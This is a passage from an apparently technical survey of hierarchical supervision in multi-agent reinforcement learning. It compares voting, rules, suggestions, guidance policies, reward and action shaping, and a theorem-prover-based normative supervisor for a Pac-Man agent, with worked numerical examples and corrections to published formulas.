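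Copying can also spread an attendance rate that works only while few clusters use it. Suppose eight clusters attend at a rate of 0.5 and the ninth sends everyone, so about 500 agents attend. If a night at an uncrowded bar gives a higher payoff than a night at home, the ninth cluster gets the highest average payoff. Once a neighbouring cluster copies it, expected attendance rises to 550, and the bar is overcrowded on most nights. A single supervisor for all 900 agents avoids both problems, which may be why Yu found the fewest overcrowded nights under full central control.

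### When the popular action is not the good one

In a plain coordination game, an action played by a share q of the population has an average payoff of 2q − 1 against a random partner, so the most popular action also has the highest payoff. A vote therefore works well there, but it discards information about margins and locations. A cluster that splits 5–4–4–3 sends out the same kind of guidance as one that votes 16–0, although the narrow winner is hardly a norm. Because the vote ignores where agents are, a supervisor also cannot distinguish a cluster divided into two halves with different subnorms from one in which the two actions are thoroughly mixed.

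Ignoring roles is more harmful. Suppose all 16 drivers in a cluster follow "yield to the left", and in one round half of them have to wait and half have to go. The vote is tied, so the supervisor picks one of the actions at random, and its guidance is wrong for half of the drivers even though all of them were following the norm. HHLS avoids this by keeping separate values for each role.

Averages also hide the spread of payoffs. Payoffs of 10, 10 and −30 have the same average as three payoffs of about −3.3, though they call for different guidance. Nor does an average show how many agents it covers. This is a problem if a supervisor chooses the best-paid action instead of taking a vote, which Yu allows, along with some combination of the most popular and the best paid. In the cluster of 16 at the start of this section, the best-paid action is b. But suppose that 14 of the agents play a, and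 12 of those match their partners, while the remaining two agents play d and happen to meet each other. Action a averages 0.71 and d averages 1, so a supervisor that followed the averages would tell 14 agents to give up a convention that they had almost established.

Another option is to give some votes more weight. Yu, Zhang and colleagues tried this without supervisors in *Emergence of Social Norms through Collective Learning in Networked Agent Societies*. Each agent worked out its best action towards each neighbour, then combined these actions into one choice by vote. It gave every neighbour an equal vote, weighted the votes by how many links each neighbour had, or weighted them by how often it had coordinated successfully with that neighbour. On a grid and on a small-world network (one with short paths between all agents), equal votes and votes weighted by links did better throughout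 than learning from one neighbour at a time. Votes weighted by past success did worse than learning from one neighbour at a time at first, but better later.

The three voting methods performed almost identically on a scale-free network, where a few agents have very many links. Link weights differ most on such a network, so any benefit from using them should have been largest there. But all the conventions in the experiment gave agents the same reward, so the results don't show whether weighted votes help a group find a better convention.

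When a rule is prescribed, a vote among subordinates can endorse breaking it. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two cooperators might earn 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. If the rule is to cooperate but ten agents in a cluster of 16 defect, defection wins the vote. It also wins on average payoff, since against random partners from the same mix defectors earn 2.5 and cooperators about 1.1. Comparing whole clusters can favour cooperation, because agents earn 3 each in a cluster of cooperators and 1 each in a cluster of defectors. With β at 0.1, however, the defectors' supervisor would copy cooperation with a probability of only 55%, and each subordinate would still gain by defecting. A supervisor meant to uphold a stated rule therefore needs to know the rule independently, because its subordinates' actions and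 payoffs may favour breaking it.

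## Binding rules, suggestions and policies that can be suspended

A supervisor has to choose how firmly to impose the behaviour it wants. In MASPA, a rule forbids a set of actions in any state that meets the rule's condition. A suggestion also has a condition and a set of actions, but it encourages or discourages those actions to a degree between −1 and 1. A degree of 0.8 strongly encourages the actions, and a degree of −0.1 mildly discourages them.

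Zhu, Zhang and Lesser, in *Combining Dynamic Reward Shaping and Action Shaping for Coordinating Multi-Agent Learning*, use both rules and suggestions in the task-allocation problem. Under their rule, the supervisor sends out its cluster's average queue length, and an agent whose queue is longer than that may not add another task to it. The suggestions encourage or discourage forwarding tasks to neighbouring clusters. If a cluster has an average load of 20 and a neighbouring cluster has 15, the supervisor encourages forwarding to that neighbour with a degree of (20 − 15) / 20 = 0.25. If the neighbour's average is 25, the degree is (20 − 25) / 25 = −0.2. Agents on the border get the full degree, and agents further inside get a weaker one. If the degree halves with each step, a suggestion of 0.25 shrinks to 0.125 and then 0.0625. It stops there because the next step would take it below 0.05,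 which Zhu and colleagues give as an example cut-off.

### Why supervisors mostly suggest

A supervisor sees more of the system than its subordinates do, but in less detail. If the average load is 20 on a subordinate's side of the border and 15 on the other, the supervisor has good reason to send work across. But the one agent that a particular subordinate can reach there may have a queue of 40, which the subordinate infers from how long its forwarded tasks take. If the supervisor has only suggested forwarding, the subordinate can give this experience more weight than the advice. If the supervisor has forbidden it to keep tasks, it must go on sending work to the overloaded neighbour until new guidance arrives.

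A mistaken rule is also hard to discover. Subordinates stop trying the forbidden action, so they have nothing to report about it, and the supervisor gets no evidence that the rule was wrong. If an action is only discouraged, agents still try it now and then and can report the results.

The load limit partly avoids these problems because each agent compares it with its own current queue, which it can measure exactly. But the limit applies even when an agent barely exceeds it. If eight agents have ten tasks each and a ninth has eleven, the average is 10.1, so the ninth has to forward its next task even though keeping it would make almost no difference.

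Zhu and colleagues also tried letting rules weaken as an agent gains experience. The agent takes a forbidden action with the probability it would have chosen for itself, multiplied by 1 − k / (k + n), where n is the number of times it has been in that state and k is 1,000. This probability is zero at first, half the agent's own after 1,000 visits, and 90% of it after 9,000. The approach makes sense for queues, since an agent may eventually know its surroundings better than the supervisor does. It would not suit a prescribed rule, which agents would still have an incentive to break. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of AI agents that act on their own initiative, excludes hard constraints from ordinary learning, so an agent can learn to act better within its limits but cannot learn to remove them.

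Nor can a designer always replace a rule with a large penalty. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for governing AI agents that act through software tools, gives a simple counterexample. A risky action earns G, except that with a small probability ε it violates a constraint and costs the agent a penalty M. The action is worth taking on average whenever

ε < G / (G + M)

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 990, the agent takes the risk whenever the chance of a violation is below 1%. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. Most negative suggestions have the same limitation, since they leave some probability that the agent will take the action. Supervisors therefore have good reason to use suggestions where their information is coarse, and to reserve rules for actions that no agent should take under any local circumstances.

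### Deriving both from one set of values

In MASPA, the designer has to work out suitable rules and suggestions for each problem. HHLS, the method of Yang and colleagues, generates both automatically from the values that a supervisor has blended with its neighbour's. For each role in the game, the supervisor standardises the values:

E′(a) = (E(a) − m) / σ

Here m is the mean of the values across all actions and σ is their standard deviation. The supervisor forbids every action that scores below −0.5 and uses the score as the degree of the suggestion.

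Suppose the six actions have values of 10, 7, 2, 0, −5 and −8. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 6.27.

| Value | Value minus mean | Score | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.44 | strong encouragement |
| 7 | 6 | 0.96 | encouragement |
| 2 | 1 | 0.16 | slight encouragement |
| 0 | −1 | −0.16 | slight discouragement |
| −5 | −6 | −0.96 | forbidden |
| −8 | −9 | −1.44 | forbidden |

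As the top row shows, degrees in HHLS can exceed 1, which MASPA does not allow.

The scores depend only on how the actions compare with one another. Values of 1.010, 1.007, 1.002, 1.000, 0.995 and 0.992 produce the same scores as those in the table, so the supervisor would forbid two actions that are nearly as good as the best. With only two actions, the scores are always 1 and −1 unless the values tie, and the supervisor forbids the worse action however small the gap. This can be useful for a convention, where agreement matters more than a small difference in value. But the supervisor's values swing so widely with each report that a few unlucky reports can lead it to forbid a good action.

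The same threshold is also much stricter in games with fewer actions. When one action has a high value and all the others share the same low value, each low-value action scores −0.71 in a three-action game, and the supervisor forbids both of them. In a six-action game, each scores −0.45, so the supervisor forbids nothing and relies on suggestions.

An HHLS rule lasts only until the next round, when the supervisor recalculates the scores. If all its subordinates obeyed, the supervisor has no new reports on the forbidden action. The action can still become available if a neighbouring supervisor values it highly or if the values of the other actions fall.

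### When supervisors disagree

In HHLS, each subordinate gets guidance from only one supervisor. The rules always leave at least one action available, because the scores average zero and so cannot all be below −0.5. Neither is guaranteed in a system with several layers. For example, a supervisor may encourage its cluster to forward work east while its superior discourages this because the whole eastern region is overloaded.

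Zhang and colleagues resolve such conflicts in MASPA by applying the most restrictive rule. If a superior sets a load limit of 12 and the supervisor below it sets one of 8, the agents follow the limit of 8. For suggestions, the method adds the strongest positive degree to the strongest negative one and ignores the rest, so degrees of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.4 combine to 0.2. Adding all three would give 0.5, which could count the same evidence twice if both positive suggestions come from the same overloaded cluster.

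Besanson arrives at similar principles for AI agents. An action is permissible only if no agent's hard constraint blocks it. When soft constraints overlap, the highest cost applies instead of the sum, because several agents may be citing the same regulation. Zhu and colleagues add two suggestions of opposite sign but keep the larger number when the signs match. Given −0.6 and −0.3, their formula as printed keeps −0.3, the weaker warning, though they probably meant to keep the stronger one.

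Adding opposite suggestions can hide a disagreement between supervisors. Degrees of 0.6 and −0.6 sum to zero, so the subordinate cannot distinguish conflicting advice from no advice. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* rules out silently averaging conflicting preferences, and Besanson requires designers either to settle conflicts in advance or to refer them to a human. Either requirement would be excessive in a task network, where agents make huge numbers of forwarding decisions and can fall back on their own experience. But if supervisors disagree about a prescribed rule, somebody may need to know.

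Letting the strictest rule win can also leave an agent with no permitted action. Suppose an agent can only keep a task, send it east or send it west, and three supervisors each forbid a different one of these options. Besanson's framework refers such cases to a human.

An agent can also break the rule that matters least. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, attach a penalty to each violation and have the agent prefer the plan with the lowest penalties when no fully compliant plan exists. In their example, a self-driving car can reach its destination through a "Do not enter" street, which carries a three-point penalty. Driving 20 mph over the limit on the last stretch adds another three points. An earlier version of the framework ranked such plans only by length, so it treated the plans with and without speeding as equally good. The penalties need to be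 set carefully, though. On the initial three-point scale, failing to stop for pedestrians is penalized no more than entering the wrong street, and Tummala and Inclezan mark that penalty for refinement.

### Law policies and guidance policies

A designer can rank policies by importance instead of adding up penalties. In *Trace-Based Specification of Law and Guidance Policies for Multi-Agent Systems* (2007), Harmon, DeLoach and Robby distinguish law policies from guidance policies. A law policy always holds, even if the system then fails to reach its goal. A guidance policy holds as long as the system can reach its goal while following it. When that becomes impossible, the system suspends guidance policies, starting with the least important. A guidance policy is therefore stricter than a suggestion, which a subordinate can override at any time.

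The policies in this work restrict how a central organisation assigns agents to roles. Harmon and colleagues simulated a conference with ten reviewers and a programme chair, under four policies:

- No agent should review more than five papers.
- The chair should not review papers.
- Every paper should receive at least three reviews.
- Nobody should review a paper by a former co-author.

The five-paper limit ranks highest. The policies on the chair and on three reviews come below it, with neither ranked above the other, and the co-author policy comes below the one on the chair. To choose between two courses of action, the system looks for a policy that ranks above all the others that either course would violate. If only one course violates that top policy, the system rejects it. If one course violates only the policy on the chair and the other violates only the policy on three reviews, both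 are acceptable because neither policy outranks the other. The number of violations doesn't matter, so no quantity of missing reviews would justify giving somebody a sixth paper. If penalties were added up instead, enough minor violations could outweigh a major one.

The experiment varied the number of submissions from 1 to 100, with 1,000 runs for each. Ten reviewers with five papers each can write 50 reviews. At three reviews per paper, that is enough for 16 papers but one short for 17. The system always failed with 17 or more papers when all the policies were laws, but always reached its goal when they were guidance policies. In those runs, the chair began to review and some papers went without their third review. As submissions increased, violations of the policy on the chair soon levelled off, which Harmon and colleagues attribute to the higher-ranking limit of five papers, while missing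 reviews kept increasing.

The system counted as successful no matter how many reviews were missing, so its perfect success rate is less impressive than it sounds. The experiment still shows that the ranking determined where the damage occurred. The designer has to judge whether a conference with many under-reviewed papers is better than no conference, and choosing guidance over law amounts to deciding that it is.

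A second simulation tested whether guidance policies have any effect when the system can suspend them. A team of five robots, two of which could vacuum, cleaned a building. The policy was that no robot should vacuum more than three rooms, because the vacuum bag then needed changing. The robots' capabilities failed at random. The policy lowered the team's success rate when it was a law, but not when it was a guidance policy. Under the guidance policy, robots still vacuumed a fourth room far less often than they did with no policy. Violations became more common as failures increased, up to the point where the team could no longer finish the job anyway.

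Harmon and colleagues designed this method for closed, cooperative systems, in which the organisation decides when to suspend a policy. The method would be harder to use where agents gain by breaking a prescribed rule and can decide for themselves that they cannot otherwise achieve the goal. Harmon and colleagues recommend law policies for matters such as security and human safety.

### Learning policies from failures

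In 2008 the group had a system write its own guidance policies (Harmon, DeLoach and colleagues, in *Leveraging Organizational Guidance Policies with Learning to Self-Tune Multiagent Systems*). Whenever an agent fails at a task, the system looks for a prohibition that would have prevented the assignment. It begins with the most general one, which forbids that assignment in every situation, and adds conditions until the prohibition no longer rules out too many assignments that went well. It measures this with the score

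1 − g / (G + B + b)

where G and B are the numbers of good and bad states that the assignment has led to, and g and b are the numbers of those that the prohibition covers. The system accepts a prohibition that scores at least 0.6.

Suppose giving a certain reviewer a theory paper has led to eight good states and two bad ones. A blanket ban covers all ten and scores 1 − 8/12 = 0.33, which is too low. A ban that applies only after the reviewer has had a theory paper might cover two of the good states and both bad ones, scoring 1 − 2/12 = 0.83, so the system adopts it.

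The main test again simulated a conference. Some reviewers never failed, others failed 70% of the time once they had completed two reviews, and a third, specialised group failed 70% of the time on certain types of paper. Harmon and colleagues compared the learning system with one that had no policies and one with policies written by an expert who knew the reviewers' weaknesses. The learning system had far fewer failures than the system without policies and did no worse than the expert's version. It always needed fewer than ten policies. One policy kept theory papers away from the specialised reviewers. Another stopped the system from giving more papers to the reviewers who failed after two reviews once they had completed one, which was one review earlier than necessary.

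A system that learns prohibitions could easily forbid too much. An early version learned to avoid bad situations without recording which assignment had caused them, and it could exclude every agent but one from a task. If that agent always failed, the system kept giving it the task forever. The final version records the assignment, so it eventually forbids the failing agent as well. No agent may then take the task, and if the prohibitions were laws, the system would stop. Because they are guidance policies, the system suspends them and picks an agent anyway. Sooner or later it picks one that succeeds and learns that this agent was not to blame for the earlier failures.

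Suspension worked less well in a simulation of robots that search for and defuse bombs. In one version, two types of patrol robot had trouble in overlapping areas. Over 1,000 runs, one type failed 133 times without learning and 12 times with it. But in another 1,000 runs that used the policies already learned, it failed 102 times. Harmon and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the policies were not ranked. The learned policies were all equally important, so when they conflicted or blocked progress, the system suspended them all at once and lost the benefit of what it had learned. They propose ranking the policies by the system's confidence in each, so that it would suspend the most doubtful ones first.

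## How subordinates change their behaviour in response

Guidance can change how an agent learns, how it chooses actions, or how it estimates their value. The founding experiments tried all three. The choice affects how quickly a subordinate responds, how easily it gets stuck, and what effect the guidance still has after the supervisor stops sending it.

### Tuning how an agent learns

In the 2015 framework of Yu and colleagues, a subordinate uses the action its supervisor sends down to adjust how it learns, rather than copying that action. If it has just played that action, it lowers its learning rate, its exploration rate or both, depending on the version of the method. Otherwise, it raises them. It makes this adjustment before updating its estimate for the round, so the supervisor's message affects how much the latest payoff counts.

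The scheme adapts "win or learn fast", a principle that Bowling and Veloso introduced in 2002, which holds that a learner should change slowly while it is winning and quickly while it is losing. In the original version, an agent is winning if it does better than its equilibrium strategy would. Here, it is winning if it agrees with its supervisor, regardless of its reward. An agent gets −1 if it plays the approved action and its partner doesn't, but it still counts as winning and so learns little from the failure.

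The learning rate α changes as follows:

after a match: α ← (1 − λ) · α

after a mismatch: α ← α + λ · (1 − α)

The parameter λ, which is 0.1 in the experiments, sets how fast the rate adjusts. A match moves the rate a tenth of the way to 0, and a mismatch moves it a tenth of the way to 1. From a starting value of 0.1, ten matches in a row lower the rate to 0.03, and ten mismatches in a row raise it to 0.69.

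The mismatch formula above is a correction. Yu's 2018 version of *The Price of Governance* and the 2019 conference version both give the new rate as (1 − α) · λ + λ, but the final λ should almost certainly be α. The error is easy to miss because both formulas raise a rate of 0.1 to 0.19. With the printed formula, however, a second mismatch would lower the rate to 0.181, and further mismatches would keep it near 0.18. An exploration rate of 0.01 would jump to 0.199 and then fall too. This contradicts the purpose of the method and the observation by Yu and colleagues that repeated failures can push the exploration rate ever higher.

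A change in the learning rate can help at the boundary between two subnorms. The left-driver on the boundary in the earlier example rates left at 0.5 and right at −0.5. Its supervisor has been sending "right" for ten rounds, so its learning rate is 0.69. When it next meets the right-driver, its estimate for left drops to about −0.53, and it tries driving on the right. At the original learning rate of 0.1, the estimate would have dropped only to 0.35, and the agent would have stayed on the left. If the right-driver has been matching its own supervisor's guidance, its learning rate is 0.03, and a failure barely changes its estimate. The boundary therefore tends to move into the left-driving area.

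An agent deep inside a subnorm is harder to influence. It earns 1 every round, so a higher learning rate only brings its estimate closer to 1. A higher exploration rate does change its behaviour, because it then tries other actions even though its current one is working. Neither adjustment uses all of the information in the supervisor's message, which names a particular action, because the subordinate only checks whether its own action matched.

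Tuning the learning rate can backfire when the rule is prescribed. Suppose the rule is to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agent defects against a cooperator, earning 5 instead of the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. The supervisor sends "cooperate", so the agent counts as losing and its learning rate rises. Its estimate for defecting then moves towards 5 faster than it would have without a supervisor. The method makes a disobedient agent more sensitive to its payoffs, which helps only if following the norm earns more.

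### Learning rate, exploration rate or both

Yu and colleagues compared three versions of the method on the ten-by-ten grid with four actions. One tuned the learning rate, one the exploration rate, and one both. With all three, agents reached a higher level of agreement than they did without supervisors. The version that tuned only the learning rate was by far the fastest. The other two started slowly because their agents spent the early rounds exploring, but they ended with more complete agreement.

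The fixed exploration rate explains part of this difference. If only the learning rate changes, each agent keeps exploring with a probability of 0.01. Even after the whole population has learned a convention, an average of one agent in 100 departs from it each round, and all 100 play the same action in only about 37% of rounds. When agents tune their exploration rates, those rates eventually fall almost to zero and the departures stop.

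The ranking also depends on how one measures speed. Over 1,000 runs, Yu and colleagues counted the steps until every agent had chosen the same action, and recorded 10,000 steps for any run in which this never happened. By this measure, tuning the learning rate was slower on average than the other versions because it occasionally failed. A few failures can dominate such an average. A method that takes 200 steps in 95% of runs and fails in the other 5% averages 690 steps.

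A designer could also lower the rates on a fixed schedule, without supervisors. Yu tested this in 2018 with flat learners whose learning or exploration rates decayed. The supervised agents still reached a higher level of agreement, especially when they tuned their exploration rates. The benefit therefore comes at least partly from the supervisors' messages, which raise the rates of nonconforming agents and lower those of the rest.

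The rates rose before they fell. In Yu's illustrated run, the learning rates started at 0.1, were higher by step 10, were falling by step 50 and had reached zero by step 1,000. With two actions, the rates rose slightly and soon dropped to nearly zero. With four actions, the learning rate still fell quickly if it was the only rate that changed, but the rates fell much more slowly in the versions that tuned exploration.

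### Why more exploration can trap an agent

Yu and colleagues explain the delay as a vicious circle. With two actions, an agent that plays the wrong one will find the right one as soon as it tries something else, but with four actions it has only one chance in three. If it picks another wrong action, its exploration rate rises again.

The update formulas suggest that an agent can keep exploring at a high rate even when its estimates are accurate. The exploration rate moves a tenth of the way towards 0 or 1 each round, so it works as a running average of how often the agent has recently differed from its supervisor. Suppose the rate has climbed to 0.75 in a game with four actions. The agent then takes its best-rated action in a quarter of rounds and each of the others equally often, so it is effectively choosing at random. However accurate its estimates are, it differs from its supervisor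 in about three rounds out of four, which keeps the exploration rate near 0.75.

This calculation assumes that an exploring agent always picks an action other than the one it rates highest. Yu and colleagues also describe exploration as choosing any action at random, which can include the highest-rated one. In that case, the exploration rate of an agent that already rates the right action highest falls by an average of 5% a round with two actions, but only 2.5% with four. This fits the reported results better, since the rates eventually fell and took longer to fall with more actions.

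A learning rate follows the same running average but does not cause this problem. When the rate is high, an agent still takes its best-rated action nearly every time, and a failure quickly lowers that action's rating.

Once both rates are close to zero, the agents have practically stopped learning. A single mismatch would raise a rate from 0 to 0.1 again, but supervisors get their guidance from votes, and when all agents play the same action, no votes dissent. This makes an established convention very stable, but it would also make the convention hard to replace if a different one became better.

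### Biasing the choice of action

MASPA acts on the choice of action instead. An agent has a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and it combines this with the supervisor's rules and suggestions to get an adapted policy. Zhu and colleagues give the probability of action a in state s as:

- 0, if a rule forbids the action
- π + π · η · d, if the suggestion degree d is zero or negative
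- π + (1 − π) · η · d, if d is positive

The factor η, between 0 and 1, is the agent's receptivity, or how much weight it gives to suggestions. It equals 1,000 / (1,000 + n) after n visits to the state, so suggestions lose influence with experience at the same rate as the weakening rules that Zhu and colleagues tried.

Suppose an agent chooses actions a, b and c with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It has visited the state 250 times, so its receptivity is 0.8. If the supervisor encourages c with a degree of 0.5, the probability of c becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46. The probabilities now add up to 1.36, so the agent has to rescale them to add up to 1, a step the formula leaves out. The table gives the rescaled probabilities for this suggestion and two alternatives.

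| Guidance | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Encourage c (0.5) | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Discourage a (−0.5) | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Forbid a | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Encouragement most affects actions that the agent rarely takes, and discouragement most affects those it takes often. A positive suggestion can raise an action's probability from zero, which is useful early in learning, when an agent may have abandoned a good action after a few bad results. For a completely inexperienced agent, which is fully receptive, a suggestion of degree −1 reduces an action's probability to zero and so works like a rule.

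Receptivity depends on the state, so an agent can rely on its own experience in familiar states and on its supervisor in unfamiliar ones. An agent that usually has a short queue will soon rely mostly on itself when its queue is short. But if it has had a very long queue only 100 times, its receptivity in that state is still 0.91.

The method is called action shaping because it changes which actions the agent tries but not how it learns from the results. If a supervisor encourages a poor action, the agent takes it more often and learns that it yields little reward. As receptivity declines, the agent increasingly acts on what it has learned, which may include that breaking a prescribed rule yields more reward.

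Supervisors in the bar experiment of Yu control the choice of action more directly. A subordinate has no estimates of its own, only a probability p of attending. After each night it moves p a tenth of the way to the rate a that its supervisor has sent:

p ← 0.9 · p + 0.1 · a

An agent that starts at 0.9 and keeps receiving a rate of 0.58 will reach about 0.69 after ten nights. Its receptivity never declines, and it has no experience of its own to weigh against bad advice. Gradual adjustment does protect it against brief errors, since a supervisor that tries a random rate for one night moves each subordinate only a tenth of the way towards that rate.

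### Changing what the actions seem to be worth

HHLS subordinates keep their own Q-values and add the same optimistic bonus as their supervisors, which gives each action an FMQ value. They then adjust this value according to the suggestion degree d. Yang and colleagues use two formulas:

E(a) = FMQ(a) · (1 + ρ · d(a))

ε ← ε · (1 − γ · d(a))

The agent uses the E-values to choose its next action. In the formula for the exploration rate ε, a is the action the agent has just played. With the published weights, ρ = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, a suggestion of degree 1 raises an action's value by 1% and lowers the exploration rate by 5%.

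The agent calculates E afresh from the FMQ value each round and does not feed it back into its Q-values, so the change in value doesn't build up over time. A suggestion can therefore generally reverse the order of two actions only when their values are close. If an agent values two actions at 30 and 29.9, degrees of 0.5 and 1 change the values to 30.15 and 30.2, and the order switches. If the values are 30 and 28, no realistic suggestion will switch the order.

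The exploration rate does depend on its previous value. It starts at 0.93, and if an agent kept playing actions with a degree of 1, the rate would take about 88 rounds to fall to 0.01. This slow decline may be one reason HHLS took a similar number of rounds on very different networks. In the first version of the study, Yang and colleagues tested four games on five types of network, and the population converged in 122 to 163 rounds in every combination.

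HHLS is also less likely to trap an agent in exploration than the match-or-mismatch scheme, because it responds to how good an action is instead of requiring a particular one. An agent that tries any encouraged action explores less afterwards. Rules help too, by removing the lowest-scoring actions. In the earlier example with six values, the four remaining actions have degrees of 1.44, 0.96, 0.16 and −0.16. If those degrees stay the same, an agent that picks among the four at random will lower its exploration rate by an average of 3% a round.

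Rules probably have a stronger direct effect than suggestions on which action a subordinate picks. When a supervisor forbids two of three actions, the subordinate must take the third in that round, whatever its own values or exploration rate. The published experiments don't show how much each kind of guidance contributes, because Yang and colleagues removed all of the supervisors' guidance at once instead of testing rules, suggestions and exploration tuning separately. In the high-penalty game with three actions, agents without guidance still found a best convention, but much more slowly, and with six actions they failed to find one.

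### When encouragement lowers a value

The formula for E is flawed because it reverses the effect of suggestions on actions with negative values. If an action is worth 10, a suggestion of degree 1 raises its value to 10.1. If it is worth −10, the same suggestion lowers its value to −10.1, so encouragement makes the action less attractive. A suggestion of degree −1 raises the value from −10 to −9.9, which makes the discouraged action more attractive. Suggestions have no effect on an action with a value of zero.

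Negative values are common in the high-penalty games, where even the best actions lose heavily against random partners. If every attempt has failed, the optimistic bonus turns into a penalty just when the agent most needs encouragement to try a good action again.

The flaw can change a subordinate's choice. Suppose it values an encouraged action at −10 and a discouraged one at −10.05, with degrees of 1 and −1. Without the suggestion, it would choose the encouraged action. The formula changes the values to −10.1 and about −9.95, so it now prefers the discouraged action.

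Both published versions of HHLS print the formula in this form, with no exception for negative values. Using the absolute value of FMQ in the adjustment would correct the error. With ρ at 0.01, the error matters only when two values are very close, and it should disappear once the population begins to coordinate and the values turn positive, so HHLS can still perform well. Increasing ρ to give suggestions more influence would also make the error larger.

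### Adding rewards to guide learning

Reward shaping changes an agent's estimates through the payoffs it learns from. When the agent updates its Q-value, it adds a bonus or penalty F to the reward r that it actually received. Zhu and colleagues convert a suggestion of degree d into

F = |r| · η · d

where η is again the agent's receptivity. They write this as two cases, one for positive rewards and one for the rest, so that encouragement always raises the total. This is the safeguard that the HHLS formula lacks. For a forbidden action, F is −|r|, with no reduction for experience.

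In task allocation, where rewards are negative, suppose forwarding a task earns a reward of −40 and receptivity is 0.8. If the supervisor encourages forwarding with a degree of 0.5, the agent adds 16 to the reward and learns from −24. If the supervisor discourages it with a degree of −0.5, the agent learns from −56, and if a rule forbids it, from −80. With reward shaping alone, the agent can still take the forbidden action, so the rule acts as a penalty instead of a hard constraint.

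The agent's estimates then reflect the supervisor's preferences as well as its own experience. In principle, this could help agents follow a prescribed rule. If a rule forbids defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, the penalty cancels the defector's payoff, and the agent learns as if it had earned 0, whether it actually earned 5 or 1. Cooperating earns 3 against another cooperator and 0 against a defector, so the agent comes to rate cooperation higher as long as it sometimes meets cooperators. But unlike a fine, F changes only the agent's calculation and not what it actually earns, so it works only if the designer controls how the agent learns. An agent free to choose its own learning method would do better to ignore F.

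### Reward shaping compared with action shaping

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference between action shaping and reward shaping with a small grid world that contains a goal worth 1 and a trap with a penalty of 0.1. An agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Action shaping can forbid the agent from heading into the trap from a neighbouring square. But an agent that walks past the trap can still slip into it, and it's hard to write rules for every square where this might happen. Reward shaping increases the trap's penalty. Because Q-learning accounts for the rewards expected from the next state, the neighbouring squares lose value too, and the agent learns to stay away from the trap.

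However, agents adapt more slowly with reward shaping than with action shaping. Suppose a cluster's average queue is 10 tasks, so an agent with 15 may not add another. If the average later rises to 20, the agent may add tasks again. With action shaping, it can do so as soon as it receives the new limit, whereas with reward shaping it still estimates a low value for adding a task until enough new experience corrects the estimate.

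The two methods therefore complement each other, and Zhu and colleagues also tested a combination in which action shaping dominates at first and then fades. They simulated task allocation among 729 agents on a 27-by-27 grid, divided into 81 clusters of nine. Tasks arrived at the boundary, in the centre or in one corner. The table gives averages over the simulation runs. For each load, Zhu and colleagues measured the time per task at the moment the system with reward shaping settled.

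| Method | Time per task, boundary | Settled at, boundary | Time per task, centre | Settled at, centre | Time per task, corner | Settled at, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisors | 45.9 | 20,500 | 56.1 | 18,500 | 82.5 | 29,000 |
| Action shaping | 33.5 | 15,000 | 37.1 | 11,000 | 47.6 | 16,000 |
| Reward shaping | 28.4 | 12,500 | 32.7 | 10,000 | 40.8 | 15,500 |
| Both | 27.6 | 8,500 | 32.0 | 9,000 | 38.5 | 12,000 |

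Action shaping alone cut the time to settle by 27% to 45%. Reward shaping cut it by more, though only slightly more under corner load. Reward shaping did worse than action shaping early on, because a penalty can affect an agent's choices only after the agent has tried the bad action and updated its estimate.

The times per task exaggerate the lasting benefit, because the systems with no supervisors or with action shaping alone were still learning when Zhu and colleagues took the measurements. The advantage of combining the methods also came mostly from faster learning. When the combined system settled, its time per task was 4% to 13% lower than with reward shaping alone. Once the system with reward shaping alone had also settled, the difference was 2% to 6%.

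The extra communication was modest. Under boundary load, the combined system used 7.2 messages per task, compared with 5.9 without supervisors. Under corner load, the two figures were almost equal.

Reward shaping would probably have less of an advantage in the norm experiments. Its main strength is spreading a warning from one state to the states that lead to it. In the road and intersection games, an agent's action doesn't affect the situation it faces next, so a warning about one situation can't spread to others.

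## Supervisors that check actions against written norms

A supervisor can enforce norms by checking an agent's possible actions against a written set of norms before the agent chooses one, instead of relying on its subordinates' reports. In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues attached such a supervisor to an agent that had already learned to play the arcade game Pac-Man (*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*).

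Pac-Man moves through a maze and tries to eat all the food pellets without running into a ghost. After it eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared", and it can eat them for 200 points each. Neufeld and colleagues added the norm that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. The agent plays for points, so it has a reason to break this norm.

### From norms to permitted actions

Before every move, the supervisor goes through four steps:

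1. It translates the state of the game into facts, such as where each ghost is and whether it is scared.
2. It combines the facts with the norms, which it holds as logical rules.
3. It runs a theorem prover, a program that derives everything that follows from the rules, to find out which actions the norms prohibit.
4. It removes those actions from the list, and the agent takes whichever of the remaining actions it rates highest.

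The Pac-Man agent can only stop or move north, south, east or west. "Eat a ghost" is not among its actions, so the supervisor also needs constitutive norms, which state that one thing counts as another in a given context. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is in the cell to the north or next to that cell. The agent can't predict where the ghost will go, so the supervisor blocks any move that might end in eating it.

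The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means a conclusion can give way to evidence against it. A strict rule always leads to its conclusion, and a defeasible rule normally does. A defeater can block a conclusion but can't establish one, which makes it suitable for expressing permissions. The designer can also give one rule priority over another. The prover derives a prohibition if some rule for it applies and every rule against it either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule.

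Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives an example from traffic law:

- Do not proceed at a red light.
- Turning right counts as proceeding.
- You may turn right at a red light if it is safe.
- Moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

Suppose that driving straight on also counts as proceeding. At a red light, the ban on proceeding then becomes a ban on going straight and a ban on turning right. If it is safe to turn, the general permission to turn right on red applies and blocks the ban on turning right. If a pedestrian is standing within a metre of the car's path, the permission does not apply and the ban stands. At a junction with a "no right turn on red" sign, the sign adds a stronger rule that defeats the permission.

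| Situation | Straight on | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | allowed | allowed | allowed |
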